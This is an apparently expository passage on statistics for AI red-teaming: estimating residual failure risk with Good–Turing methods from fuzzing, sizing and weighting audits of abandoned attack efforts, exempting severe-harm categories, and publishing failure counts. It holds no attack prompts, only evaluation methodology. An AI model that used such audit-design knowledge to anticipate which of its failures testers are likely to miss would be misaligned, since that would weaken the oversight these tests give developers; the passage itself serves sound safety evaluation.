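Fuzzing tools send a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Even if nothing crashes, the next input might expose a bug. *STADS* (2018) estimates this residual risk with a method from ecology. An ecologist who keeps seeing new species has probably not seen them all. To estimate the chance that the next observation will be a new species, the Good–Turing method divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of observations. In fuzzing, a species is a path through the program's code.

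A red team could estimate the chance that its next random effort will reveal a new kind of failure by counting the kinds it has seen only once. If 1,000 random efforts reveal 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, that chance is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If no effort has produced a failure, the team could count kinds of reply instead. This gives an upper bound on the chance of a failure, because a first failure would be a new kind of reply, but most new kinds of reply are harmless.

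Such bounds can be very loose when one test reveals many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run of a program reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. The Good–Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain a piece of code seen only once, rather than the pieces themselves, and get 3 in 100. On real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

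Triage causes the opposite error. Many fuzzing tools change their inputs in response to earlier results, as a red team does when it follows a signal. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these tools, partly because the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the tool learns. An engineer who relied on these estimates might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. A red team should therefore apply the Good–Turing estimate to randomly chosen efforts, not to those selected by triage.

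### Audit size, exemptions and disclosure

Red teams should size an audit by how many missed failures they could accept. According to a complaint published on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, lawyers habitually sample for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2% to 5% without considering their data. A margin of five percentage points is useless if the failure rate is below 1%.

To show that N stopped efforts missed no more than M failures, a team needs about 3N/M audits that find no failures. With 10,000 stopped efforts and a limit of 20 failures, that is 1,500 audits. If one of them finds a failure, the upper bound rises from 20 to about 32, so the team should plan for a larger sample if it expects to find any.

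A team can audit some stopped efforts more often than others. Under the square-root rule of Uesato and colleagues, it would audit efforts with a 4% predicted chance of failure twice as often as those with a 1% chance. It should also give every stopped effort a minimum chance of being audited, such as one in 50, so that no failure is weighted by more than 50. In a simulation in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), audits that adapted to earlier results cost about 10% less than audits at a fixed rate, as long as the researchers weighted the results. Relying on a biased judge without any audits never identified the best option.

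If a team watches the audit results and stops when they look good, an ordinary confidence interval will be too optimistic. The team should either fix the sample size in advance or use an interval designed for continuous checking, such as the one by Ameur and colleagues, which remains valid whenever the team stops. When an audit finds a failure, the team should investigate similar abandoned efforts but leave those follow-ups out of the estimate, because they weren't chosen at random.

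Some efforts should be exempt from triage:

- **Severe harms.** If one failure would be unacceptable, the team should finish every effort in that category. If 400 of the 10,000 stopped efforts concern biological weapons, this takes 36,000 calls, or 4% of what triage saved.
- **New attack families and targets.** The team has no evidence that the signal works on them.
- **Categories without past successes.** Nobody can measure a signal's recall where there has been nothing to recall.

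Attacks that tend to succeed late, which successive halving often drops, need at least a higher audit rate.

Readers can't interpret a failure rate or a clean result without knowing which efforts the team abandoned. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. The unit can also be unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful replies to four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt, so readers can't work out how often a single reply was harmful.

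Legal practice offers a model here too. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) includes a section on disclosures for steps that exclude documents from review. A red team that uses triage should publish the following for each category of harm:

- the number of efforts started, stopped, audited and exempted
- the signal, each checkpoint and the cut-off, and whether the team fixed them in advance
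- each effort's chance of selection for the audit
- failures among continued and audited efforts, counted separately
- the weighted failure rate and the estimated recall, with confidence intervals
- the full budget per effort, the judge, and the judge's known error rates

If an audit finds no failures, the team should publish the upper bound on the failure rate and the number of failures it allows among the stopped efforts. A developer deciding whether to keep testing learns much more from "up to about 100 failures among 10,000 stopped efforts" than from "no failures in 300 audits."
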